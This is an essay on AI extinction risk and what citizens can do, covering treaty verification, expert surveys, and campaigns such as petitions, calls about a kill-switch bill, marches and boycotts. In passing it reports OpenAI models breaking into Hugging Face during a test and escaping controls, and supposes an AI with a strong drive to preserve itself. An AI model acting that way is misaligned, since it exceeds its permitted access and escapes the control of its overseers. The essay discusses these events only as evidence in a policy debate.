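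In *AI is not inevitable*, his founding post for Evitable, he also responds to the objection that nuclear weapons spread despite decades of controls. He argues that governments would be more willing to prevent superintelligence because it doesn't exist yet, whereas countries could only start limiting nuclear weapons after somebody had built them. He concludes that the barriers are "political, not technical". He writes that half the battle is getting people to understand how dire the situation is, and the other half is showing them that "they still have power", at least for now.

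Krueger makes a good case that governments could stop the largest training projects. Showing that ordinary people have this power requires a further argument, since a voter in Ohio can press her senator but has no vote in China. Evitable planned to address the American part of this problem by making the 2026 midterm elections a kind of referendum on building more advanced AI.

The fundraising page also says the campaign could do harm, most likely by polarizing the debate along party lines, which is the backlash in the table above. Evitable planned to test its messages and avoid politically coded language. A group that takes this risk seriously gives its supporters more reason to think their contributions will help. One donor, JJ Hepburn, wrote on the page that the number of donors mattered more than the amount of money. If so, a $10 donation can matter, because it adds as much to the count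 as a large one.

### Would rivals stop, and at what cost?

The usual reply to Krueger is that if the United States stops, China will build superintelligence instead. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, the hosts played a clip of President Trump saying he didn't want restrictions that would put the country second to China. "Whoever wins with AI is going to win," he said. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disputes a more technical version of this argument, that the United States would have to race because it couldn't check whether China had slowed down.

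Krueger partly agrees. He told Democracy Now! that countries will feel they should keep going if they suspect their rivals of continuing in secret, so an agreement has to let each side check on the other. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a low-tech way to do this, in which international inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. According to openparliament.ca, Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments might also track where chips are and allow the chips to run only approved types of AI.

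These measures are a better answer to the claim that nobody could detect a large violation than to the claim that somebody would attempt one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes "a substantial risk of defection", since a country may see a strategic advantage in cheating. Controls on hardware will also weaken if better algorithms let people train powerful models with fewer chips. That is a reason to act soon, but it also makes a permanent ban look less plausible than a ten-year one.

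Enforcement could be expensive and dangerous. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI considers sanctions against countries that violate a treaty, and even the destruction of their infrastructure. An attack on a nuclear power's data centers could start a war. Mattila worries instead that the plan would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. Krueger answered that letting powerful AI spread and then policing its use would be worse, because officials would have to watch what everyone does on their computers. He's right that inspecting a few hundred large buildings is less intrusive, but it still requires a great deal of trust in the inspectors.

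Stopping would also mean giving up benefits. Democracy Now!'s Nermeen Shaikh asked Krueger about a project that trained AI on hundreds of thousands of heart recordings and found a signal that can help doctors identify people at high risk of sudden cardiac arrest, which kills 300,000 Americans a year. Krueger replied that many medical uses already exist and needn't disappear. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also propose to keep current, safe AI available. That would be easier under their plan than under Krueger's, because he wants to remove many of the chips that today's AI runs on. Neither plan can save patients who need a treatment that only a more powerful model would have found in time. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the cost of removing the chips was "well worth paying if necessary",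 which is persuasive only if the danger is as great as he thinks.

Someone who doubts that a permanent ban would hold can still think that something can be done. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, holds that people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040. If that's true, one person's effort can still affect when superintelligence arrives and how ready the world is.

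### How a belief in inevitability can come true

The belief in inevitability that Weizenbaum criticized can help produce the result it predicts. A voter who thinks nobody can stop AI doesn't ask candidates about it. The candidates hear nothing, decide voters don't care and propose nothing. The voter then sees that no politician is trying, and takes this as proof she was right.

Countries can trap themselves in the same way. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, a speaker explains that each side's fear of what a rival could do with a more powerful model is enough to keep both building. An example with invented scores shows how a country's choice can depend entirely on how likely it thinks its rival is to stop. Suppose two countries each get 4 points if both stop and 2 if both race. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both would like to stop together, but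 a country that sees a 50% chance of its rival stopping expects 2 points from stopping and 2.5 from racing, so it races. At an 80% chance, it expects 3.2 from stopping and 2.8 from racing, so it stops.

Suppose a country would get 5 points by racing alone, because it wants to win more than it fears the technology. It will race even if it is certain that its rival will stop. Changing its beliefs about the rival or telling it that AI is a political choice won't help, because it prefers to race. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he sees the contest this way. In that case, campaigners would have to persuade leaders that superintelligence is dangerous even to the country that builds it first, or get them to accept penalties that make racing alone worth less than stopping together.

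## Must you be sure the danger is real before you act?

Leaders who want to win a race to superintelligence will ask how anyone knows it is dangerous, and so will many ordinary people. In September 2026, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. Constantin reports Huang's answer: "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions." According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang added that the figure wasn't grounded in research and that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college.

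Hinton replied in an interview with the Guardian on October 13 that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing, and that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance."

It isn't clear which event the 10% to 20% refers to. Scribner describes it as the chance of societal collapse, and Constantin as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. People could survive a collapse, so these are very different forecasts.

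The dispute matters much more for extinction risk, where the only way to be sure is to wait and see, than for harms that researchers have already measured, such as the errors that Gender Shades found in facial analysis software.

### Would you get on the bus?

Hinton's comparison shows that a danger doesn't have to be likely or proven before you have a reason to avoid it. Huang is right that the 10% isn't a measured rate, as Hinton admits, but that doesn't make the risk small. You shouldn't board a bus if nobody has inspected its brakes, even though you don't know the chance of a crash.

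Someone who stays off the bus usually waits only 20 minutes for another, but halting AI could mean going without medical treatments for years. A better comparison might be a man who is having a heart attack and has no other way to reach the hospital. He might sensibly accept a 10% chance of a crash. A bus passenger also decides only for himself, whereas a few AI companies are taking the risk for everyone. That makes the risk harder to justify, but it also means that individuals can't opt out of it.

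How likely a danger has to be before you act therefore depends on what you give up by taking the precaution and how well it works. Suppose AI might kill all 8 billion people, and each precaution below would cause some deaths by delaying useful technology. The figures for deaths from delay and for how well each precaution works are invented.

| Precaution | Lives it costs | Share of the risk it removes | Saves more lives than it costs if the risk is above |
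|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety tests | 1 million | 10% | 0.125% |
| Ten-year halt that most countries obey | 50 million | 50% | 1.25% |
| Ten-year halt that rivals evade | 50 million | 2% | 31% |

In the second row, for example, halving a 1.25% risk lowers it by 0.625 percentage points, and 0.625% of 8 billion is 50 million. Someone who puts the risk at either 5% or 20% should support the tests and the halt that countries obey, but reject the halt that rivals evade. Someone who puts it at 0.5% should support only the tests. With these numbers, it hardly matters whether Hinton's figure should be 10% or 20%, and much more whether the risk is below 1% and whether a halt would work.

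### What do AI researchers think the risk is?

When experts disagree, one way to choose between them is to count how many hold each view. The best-known survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability of the danger is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 1,321 researchers answered it. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

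The 5% is often quoted as the chance of extinction, but the survey question also covers a future in which people survive and permanently lose control. It sets no date, whereas Hubinger's estimate was for extinction within a decade. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's approach. When asked for a percentage, someone who thinks an outcome extremely unlikely may write 1% simply because 0.001% looks odd.

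Experts' forecasts can change greatly with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for "full automation of labor" differed by more than 69 years from their median date for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, put the response rate at 15% and worried that researchers who don't care about the risk never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues took steps to limit such bias and to check for it. People who expect a lot from AI may also be more likely to answer, which could push the estimates either way. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organization ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 the organization was still promising the results.

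Other surveys have asked different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% saw more benefits than risks, 9% saw more risks than benefits, and 33% thought they were about equal. The team also asked "What worries you most about AI?", and writes in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the usual answer was something other than extinction. These results don't contradict a median of 5%, because researchers who worry most about another harm may still want precautions against extinction.

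Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in November in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But a researcher could favor that policy out of concern about job losses or cyberattacks.

The surveys are good evidence that more than a fringe of researchers takes extinction seriously, and equally good evidence that the field as a whole doesn't expect it. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The surveys can't show what the risk really is, because the respondents had no measured rate to consult either.

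### Whom should an outsider believe?

Huang says people who warn of doom have a "horrible" track record. Hinton did make a bad mistake in 2016, when he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But he had also bet his career on neural networks when most of his colleagues thought they would never amount to much, so not all his predictions have been wrong.

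Track records are hard to use in deciding whose estimate of the danger to believe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections, gave estimates of extinction risk from AI roughly a tenth as high as those of specialists. That record may be only weak evidence for the lower number, because being good at forecasting in general may not help much with AI. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%, and it did win gold that year. Nobody can build up a record on extinction itself, since anyone who predicts every year that it won't happen will be right until it does.

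It's also reasonable to ask who gains. Nvidia earns more if companies keep building, while Huang has suggested that some of the alarm is meant to win business for the cybersecurity industry. A financial interest is a reason to check someone's claims with people who don't share that interest, but it doesn't make the claims wrong.

Selection effects are easier to miss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates that circulated after Coxon resigned. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Journalists quote people because they say striking things, so a reader who sees several such figures in a week may conclude too quickly that experts expect to die. Audiences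 select themselves too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began.

Asking a chatbot doesn't help much. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary far less than researchers' do, probably because the models learned from much the same writing, including published surveys. Matching answers from several chatbots therefore add little to the answer from one.

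It is more useful to find out where the experts part company. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the danger into four statements:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
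- D: even if B or C happens, existing defenses will protect us.

He then combines their probabilities:

*risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))*

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. Suppose a worried person gives A, B and C 50% each and D 80%. The risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. A more relaxed person says 20% for A, 20% for B, 10% for C and 95% for D, and gets 0.28%. The first result is about 27 times the second, though neither set of answers is obviously foolish, which helps explain how sensible people can disagree so much. The breakdown also gives outsiders specific questions to ask, such as why the relaxed person trusts our defenses so much. But the list leaves out some routes to disaster, such as people gradually handing over control because it's convenient.

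Someone who can't decide which side is right shouldn't treat the risk as zero. If you think there is a four in five chance that LeCun's side is right and the risk is practically nil, and a one in five chance that Hinton is right and the risk is 10%, your own estimate should be about 2%. This works only if you have some reason to take both sides seriously. Otherwise anyone who claimed the world was ending would raise your estimate, even without evidence.

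If governments follow Hinton and the danger turns out to be imaginary, people lose some years of benefits and can then lift the restrictions, but if governments follow Huang and the danger is real, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. That favors caution, although less clearly than it first seems, because officials may keep powers they no longer need and a less careful country may take the lead. Huang also supports some caution. According to Constantin, he told Klein that AI labs shouldn't ship systems they don't control. So he and Hinton disagree partly about who has to show that a company is in control, and when.

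### Is the greater danger the people who control AI?

Some critics of extinction warnings are at least as suspicious of AI companies as Hinton is. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied to the Statement on AI Risk in the month it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a "rogue human" with an AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They wrote that the greatest risks of past technologies came from the people who used them to gather wealth and power. They argued that the industry leaders who had signed the statement were in the best position to do this with AI, and that the rules those leaders wanted would strengthen them further.

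They also thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was a long way off, and that if not, the executives among them ought to shut down their data centers immediately. That was a fair guess about the signatories in 2023, but it is less plausible now that some safety researchers at the companies talk about it happening within the next ten years. This makes the challenge to the executives stronger.

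Their worry about power has held up better. It is a reason to examine who would benefit from a particular rule, but not to wait for proof. Lazar and colleagues themselves endorsed the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty doesn't excuse failing to guard against serious harm. They wanted institutions that deal with today's risks and can adapt as people learn more.

Narayanan has since developed the case with Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist at Princeton. In a 2024 essay, they argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting old craters and calculating what an impact would do, but for AI they have no record of similar events and no accepted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to change society over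 decades, because businesses and laws adapt slowly, and they think people can control it with familiar methods like monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They prefer policies that would help whichever forecast is right, and they oppose keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, since this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those few failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat 10% like a figure from an insurance table. But if the estimates are too unreliable to justify a halt, they can't show that the risk is negligible either. Their point about slow adoption is little reassurance about an AI that breaks into other people's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, because such an AI can harm people who haven't adopted it. They could answer that ordinary security would have prevented the break-in. If so, governments have a good reason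 to require that security.

### Can a tiny chance of disaster justify anything?

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway and promises to use magic to repay him with an astronomical reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But however small a probability he gives to the promise being kept, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet a good bet on average.

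The expected-benefit formula for one person's action has the same weakness. If a tiny chance of saving humanity outweighs everything else, then anyone with a story about the end of the world can demand your savings. Someone else could demand them for the opposite cause by claiming that only a superintelligence can save us. When the probabilities are that small, nobody has evidence about which story is more likely.

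A risk of several percent is far larger than the tiny probabilities in the mugger's argument. People buy insurance against house fires that are much less likely, and American aviation rules aim to keep catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to about one in a billion flight hours. A 5% risk of killing all 8 billion people comes to 400 million deaths on average, so the case for acting doesn't depend on the trillions who might live in the future. A campaigner who says those trillions would justify a halt even if the risk were one in a billion is making the mugger's argument.

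Your own chance of preventing the catastrophe is still tiny, like a voter's chance of deciding an election. But past campaigns provide some evidence about how small contributions add up, and nobody has such evidence about the mugger's magic.

### What does uncertainty leave of the duty?

Someone who has just heard that AI might kill everyone, and has no idea whether to believe it, has no duty to devote her career to the problem. She may well have a duty to spend an evening looking into it, perhaps by reading Bengio and then Narayanan and Kapoor. A legislator about to vote on an AI bill has a duty to look into it much more thoroughly, because his mistake would affect millions of people.

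The next steps are those that are cheap or easy to undo, like outside testing and a public record of incidents. In the table above, tests were worth their cost even at a risk of 1 in 800, so people who disagree about nearly everything else could support them. Tests also show whether stronger measures are necessary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some support for moderate measures. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if the world carried on as usual. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. These are opinions about what precautions would do, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the study provides little evidence about extinction.

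Waiting for certainty is also risky. Bengio mentions the Collingridge dilemma: while a technology is new, nobody knows enough to regulate it well, and by the time its harms are obvious, too many people depend on it to change it easily. He recommends starting early with general measures such as monitoring, licensing and audits, after weighing the pros and cons of each. The evidence required should also depend on whether a step can be undone. A government can end a six-month pause, but a company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so the company should have to produce more evidence before it acts.

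Drastic steps, such as quitting a career or backing an indefinite ban, require better reasons. A person needs grounds to think that the risk is at least a few percent and that the step would reduce it. Coxon had worked on the systems he was worried about. A nurse who has read one alarming article knows far less and would be unwise to quit her job over it. She could instead decide now what would lead her to do more, such as another escape like the one at OpenAI, and what would reassure her, such as independent testers repeatedly failing to make a model evade its controls.

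## What do researchers ask people to do?

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts didn't tell people what to do if they decided that the danger deserved some of their time. Forlini (2026) made this complaint in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, two days after Coxon published the posts. A friend who reports on arts and culture had asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini found no answer in the posts because Coxon's main request was to other AI researchers.

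She pointed out that Coxon hadn't suggested a law, named a project that a company could shut down, or shared emails or screenshots to show what went wrong. She thought something might already have changed if he had been more specific. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and expected the fear to lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, since he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public.

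Krietzberg is right, though Coxon was objecting to the race itself. The complaint about what people should do is stronger. Coxon did suggest a temporary ban on improving models, but only a government can impose one. Forlini's friend still wouldn't know whom to call or what to say.

One reply is that naming a danger is useful in itself. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, argues that society won't stop a reckless race if it doesn't know that one is happening. Forlini partly agrees. She thinks Coxon may have made it easier for other researchers to speak by showing that they can do so without proof. Researchers who warn of a danger also don't have to know what people should do about it if others do. On the day Forlini's article appeared, someone named Courtney started a letter to the Senate, which Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced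 AI Development!* lets people sign by text message. The letter asks senators to cosponsor Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

But a warning with no request attached can also backfire, because some people who hear that a technology could kill everyone conclude that it must be very powerful and that they should build it first. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky regret some effects of early warnings by their organization, MIRI. MIRI introduced the founders of what became Google DeepMind to their first major funder, and Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

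### Talking about it and signing statements

The easiest request is to learn about the danger and tell other people. In MIRI's *Take Action*, the "primary call to action" is to "start conversations with others about these risks". MIRI tells readers not to assume that somebody else is handling the problem until they can see for themselves that somebody is. It recommends reaching many people at once, for example by appearing on a podcast with hundreds of listeners, which may be a better use of an hour than talking to one friend. MIRI expects policymakers to respond once they hear serious concern from both experts and the public.

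MIRI concedes that raising awareness "can't save the world on its own". It also warns against choosing an action just because something must be done. That warning applies to conversations too, since a person can talk about AI for years without changing what anyone does.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for people new to the subject, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. According to a semi-outsider's review, in the last chapter they ask politicians to regulate computing power and negotiate treaties, journalists to investigate the risks and give them prominence, and citizens to campaign without despairing. The reviewer took the argument seriously but wasn't persuaded, and thought the policy proposals neglected whether countries would ever agree to them.

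The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Anyone can sign it in about a minute. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and controllably. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

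The institute says it wants to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, much as the one-sentence statement of 2023 did for extinction risk. An ordinary person's signature does little for that aim, but it matters for the second condition, strong public support, because a company can hardly claim such support while large numbers of people are signing against it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition is met, which made it easier to sign but would make it harder to turn into law.

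Video makers lead a newer campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, whose signatories "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". The form has a field for a postal code so that the organizers can send each signature to the signer's own representative. The Center for AI Safety also planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026.

Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) has an unusually specific target of one million signatures, which the group says would be a "powerful public mandate". But signers ask only that AI serve humanity and that governments hold powerful companies accountable, so nearly every politician could agree and still vote either way on any AI bill.

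### Half a minute on the telephone

A call to a legislator can be much more specific. The website 5 Calls gives Americans phone numbers and scripts. Its page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* has text from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Callers give their name, city and ZIP code, then urge the member of Congress to "cosponsor and support H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act". They add that AI is developing at a speed that could exceed human understanding, and that companies need the tools to regain control in an emergency. The script takes about half a minute to read aloud.

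Callers who reach voicemail should leave their full street address so that the office counts the call. According to the League of Women Voters' *LWVUS Lobby Day* (2025), congressional staff add up each day's calls, emails and letters from constituents on each issue, and often use the totals to decide whether and how the member will respond. A call therefore needs to come from the member's district and make clear what the caller wants, but it doesn't need to be eloquent.

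Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system can cause catastrophic harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

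The 5 Calls page opens with the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Someone who calls because of the break-in could reasonably ask the representative to extend the bill to such incidents as well.

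The bill also asks for far less than ControlAI wants, since a company could build a superintelligence and still comply by fitting it with a switch. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares raises a worry about modest bills, using the example of SB 1047, a California bill that a friend helped draft out of concern about extinction. Politicians thought it was an attempt to bend the rules of an ordinary young industry in somebody's favor. Soares thinks this was natural, because people who believed that everyone might die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports. He admits that he and his friend each saw the episode as support for what they already thought.

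A shutdown power addresses the danger more directly than an annual report does, so the mismatch is smaller. A caller who wants more can ask for both. On its current action page, MIRI asks people to tell their representatives to push for an international pause. ControlAI offers tools in *How You Can Help* for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes, and says that every call, email and letter "makes a massive difference". That's an exaggeration, but three minutes is not much time to give for a small chance of changing a decision.

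### Withholding money and giving it

People who want to avoid AI products can refuse a particular use, as Buolamwini and colleagues suggest with airport face scans, or buy less from the companies that make them. *The AI Resist List*, a 2026 guide to resisting large AI firms, calls the companies behind products like Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT "empires" that use up land, energy, labor and water, and weaken institutions while gathering resources for themselves. Its reasons for resisting them have little to do with extinction.

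In *Boycott AI*, Sardina goes through companies one by one. For Amazon, he asks readers to look for an item elsewhere first and to use Amazon only if they can't find it. He would rather have 100 boycotters who sometimes lapse than one who never does. Even if those 100 people each cut their spending by only a tenth, they would withhold as much as ten people who stop altogether, and they are probably easier to recruit.

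A boycott is meant to make managers fear losing customers. Sardina admits that much of Amazon's revenue comes from businesses that rent its data centers, not from shoppers. Someone who buys a kettle at a local store instead of from Amazon therefore puts little pressure on the part of the company that matters most for AI. Canceling a paid chatbot subscription targets AI more directly, especially if the customer tells the company why, because managers may otherwise assume the price was too high.

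Donations are meant to pay for people who work full time on persuading others. In its December 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) reported a communications team of about seven, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and planned to expand it in 2026. MIRI said members of Congress had told it that the book influenced their thinking, but that it "remains to be seen" how far this would lead to action.

An organization that warns of a catastrophe and then asks for money has a financial interest in being believed. MIRI reduces this problem a little on its advice page by listing other groups that accept donations, including some it doesn't fully agree with. Donors should still ask what another $1,000 would pay for. A small group may put it to good use, but campaigners won't win by outspending AI lobbyists. PauseAI noted in September 2025 that these lobbyists had announced plans to spend more than $100 million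 against regulation.

### A march that needs 100,000 people

The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where visitors can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. The organizers would then set a date, normally with at least a month's notice. If they never reach that number, they will work on other strategies. By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 had asked for updates.

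The march's organizers think large marches can be very powerful but that small ones can send the wrong message. In *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, the pledge page's designer also doubts that small protests achieve anything. People pledge to march only if enough others do. This addresses a collective action problem, because nobody has to buy a ticket to Washington without knowing whether a crowd will be there.

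MIRI tells people that because of the threshold, "you can be sure your presence will count". This isn't quite right, because one more marcher hardly changes a crowd of 100,000. Pledging matters more than marching, since a pledge may persuade other people to pledge and might even be the one that reaches the threshold. But someone can also pledge, feel that she has done her part, and never have to do anything.

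Other organizers open their marches to anyone. In September 2026, *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes* invited people to walk from OpenAI to Anthropic to San Francisco's City Hall. The marchers would call on the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a slowdown of frontier development in the city. Anyone can check whether the officials do this. But a company could train its models elsewhere, and Yudkowsky and Soares think even a ban by one country would fail for that reason.

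### Changing careers

The most demanding request on MIRI's advice page is to work on the problem for a living. MIRI ranks policy and advocacy highly, especially work toward an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and physical equipment that governments would need to shut down dangerous projects anywhere. This is much broader than the switch in Lieu's bill. MIRI also suggests work in forecasting and in computer security, to prevent the theft of dangerous models.

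MIRI is lukewarm about research on making AI behave as people intend, though it once specialized in this work. It thinks researchers are very unlikely to solve the problem for superintelligence soon, and that such research often helps companies make models more capable. A safety researcher at Anthropic would dispute both points. So a student who accepts the warning can get opposite career advice from two equally worried people.

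Not all advocacy jobs require technical training. In September 2025 PauseAI advertised four paid posts: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for its British and French chapters. People who can't change jobs can volunteer. PauseAI reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, speaking on Steven Bartlett's podcast, suggested joining a group like theirs.

| Request | Cost to the person | Who is meant to be moved | What would count as success |
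|---|---|---|---|
| Learn and talk | Minutes to hours | Friends and colleagues, then voters | Listeners raise the subject with others |
| Sign a statement | About a minute | Lawmakers, and experts who have kept quiet | Officials adopt the demand |
| Call about the Kill Switch Act | A few minutes | One member of Congress | The member cosponsors the bill |
| Buy less from AI companies | Inconvenience, sometimes higher prices | Company managers | A company changes its conduct to keep customers |
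| Donate to MIRI | Any amount | The public and officials its staff talk to | Officials back an international agreement |
| March in Washington | A day or more, plus travel | National leaders | They endorse a treaty and begin drafting it |
| Change careers | Years, and perhaps lower pay | Depends on the job | Useful work that nobody else would have done |

The result of the telephone call is the easiest to check, because anyone can look up who has cosponsored a bill. The call is probably the best choice for someone who wants to do one thing this week and find out whether it worked, though the bill would do far less than a treaty.

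### Why do campaigners want allies they disagree with?

MIRI advises that a large coalition will probably achieve more than a small, passionate one, and that it would be very bad if AI became a fight between parties. MIRI wants a treaty, which the United States can ratify only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve it. One party can rarely manage that alone, and other countries won't rely on an American promise that the next president is likely to cancel.

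Several campaigns have followed this advice. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders and public figures from the left and right. In March 2026, conservative, progressive and civil society groups announced shared principles on AI (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*).

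People in such a coalition don't have to share a reason. One video maker signed the Team Human statement to protect the environment, and another signed it to fight misinformation. Both can honestly support a slowdown. Soares objects only when people who fear extinction hide that fear and talk about job losses or deepfakes instead. He argues that listeners notice something is wrong, and that rules against deepfakes wouldn't stop a superintelligence. Members' different reasons could still split the coalition later if a government offers strict rules on misinformation but no slowdown.

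The wording of a request also affects who joins. One commenter on *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* had pledged despite disagreeing with the book, but suspected that the book's claim that everyone will die puts off many people who would gladly march against building superintelligence. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a speaker at a San Francisco march in the spring of 2026 writes that most of the protesters seemed to already think AI was quite likely to kill everyone. *You should come to the AI protest* urges people to attend even if they disagree with some of the speeches and chants, because otherwise the public will hear only the views they disagree with.

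The tools that campaigners use can make a campaign seem partisan. The Kill Switch Act has a Republican sponsor, Moran, and nothing in the telephone script would bother a conservative. But 5 Calls' *Getting started* page invites visitors to "make calls in support of progressive issues". A conservative who wants to support the bill may leave after reading that, and Republican offices would then get fewer calls.

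## Do warnings from scientists move people to act?

Researchers who ask people to call Congress or march in Washington assume that a warning can move people to act. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, mostly with warnings about disease, smoking and dangerous driving. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change what people do by frightening them.

### When does fear lead to action?

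One of the best-known theories of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In the model, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarizes it, people's response to a threat depends on their efficacy beliefs. If they think the recommended action would work and that they can take it, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message.

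Some people will dismiss a warning that AI could kill everyone unless it also gives them something to do and a reason to think it would help. If a city writes to residents that their tap water contains lead, and adds that a filter removes the lead and the library is giving filters away, most people will probably get one. If the letter only describes what lead does to children's brains, some people will put it in a drawer and decide that the city is exaggerating. David Krueger tries to give people a reason to think that acting would help by telling them that the public "still have power" over AI.

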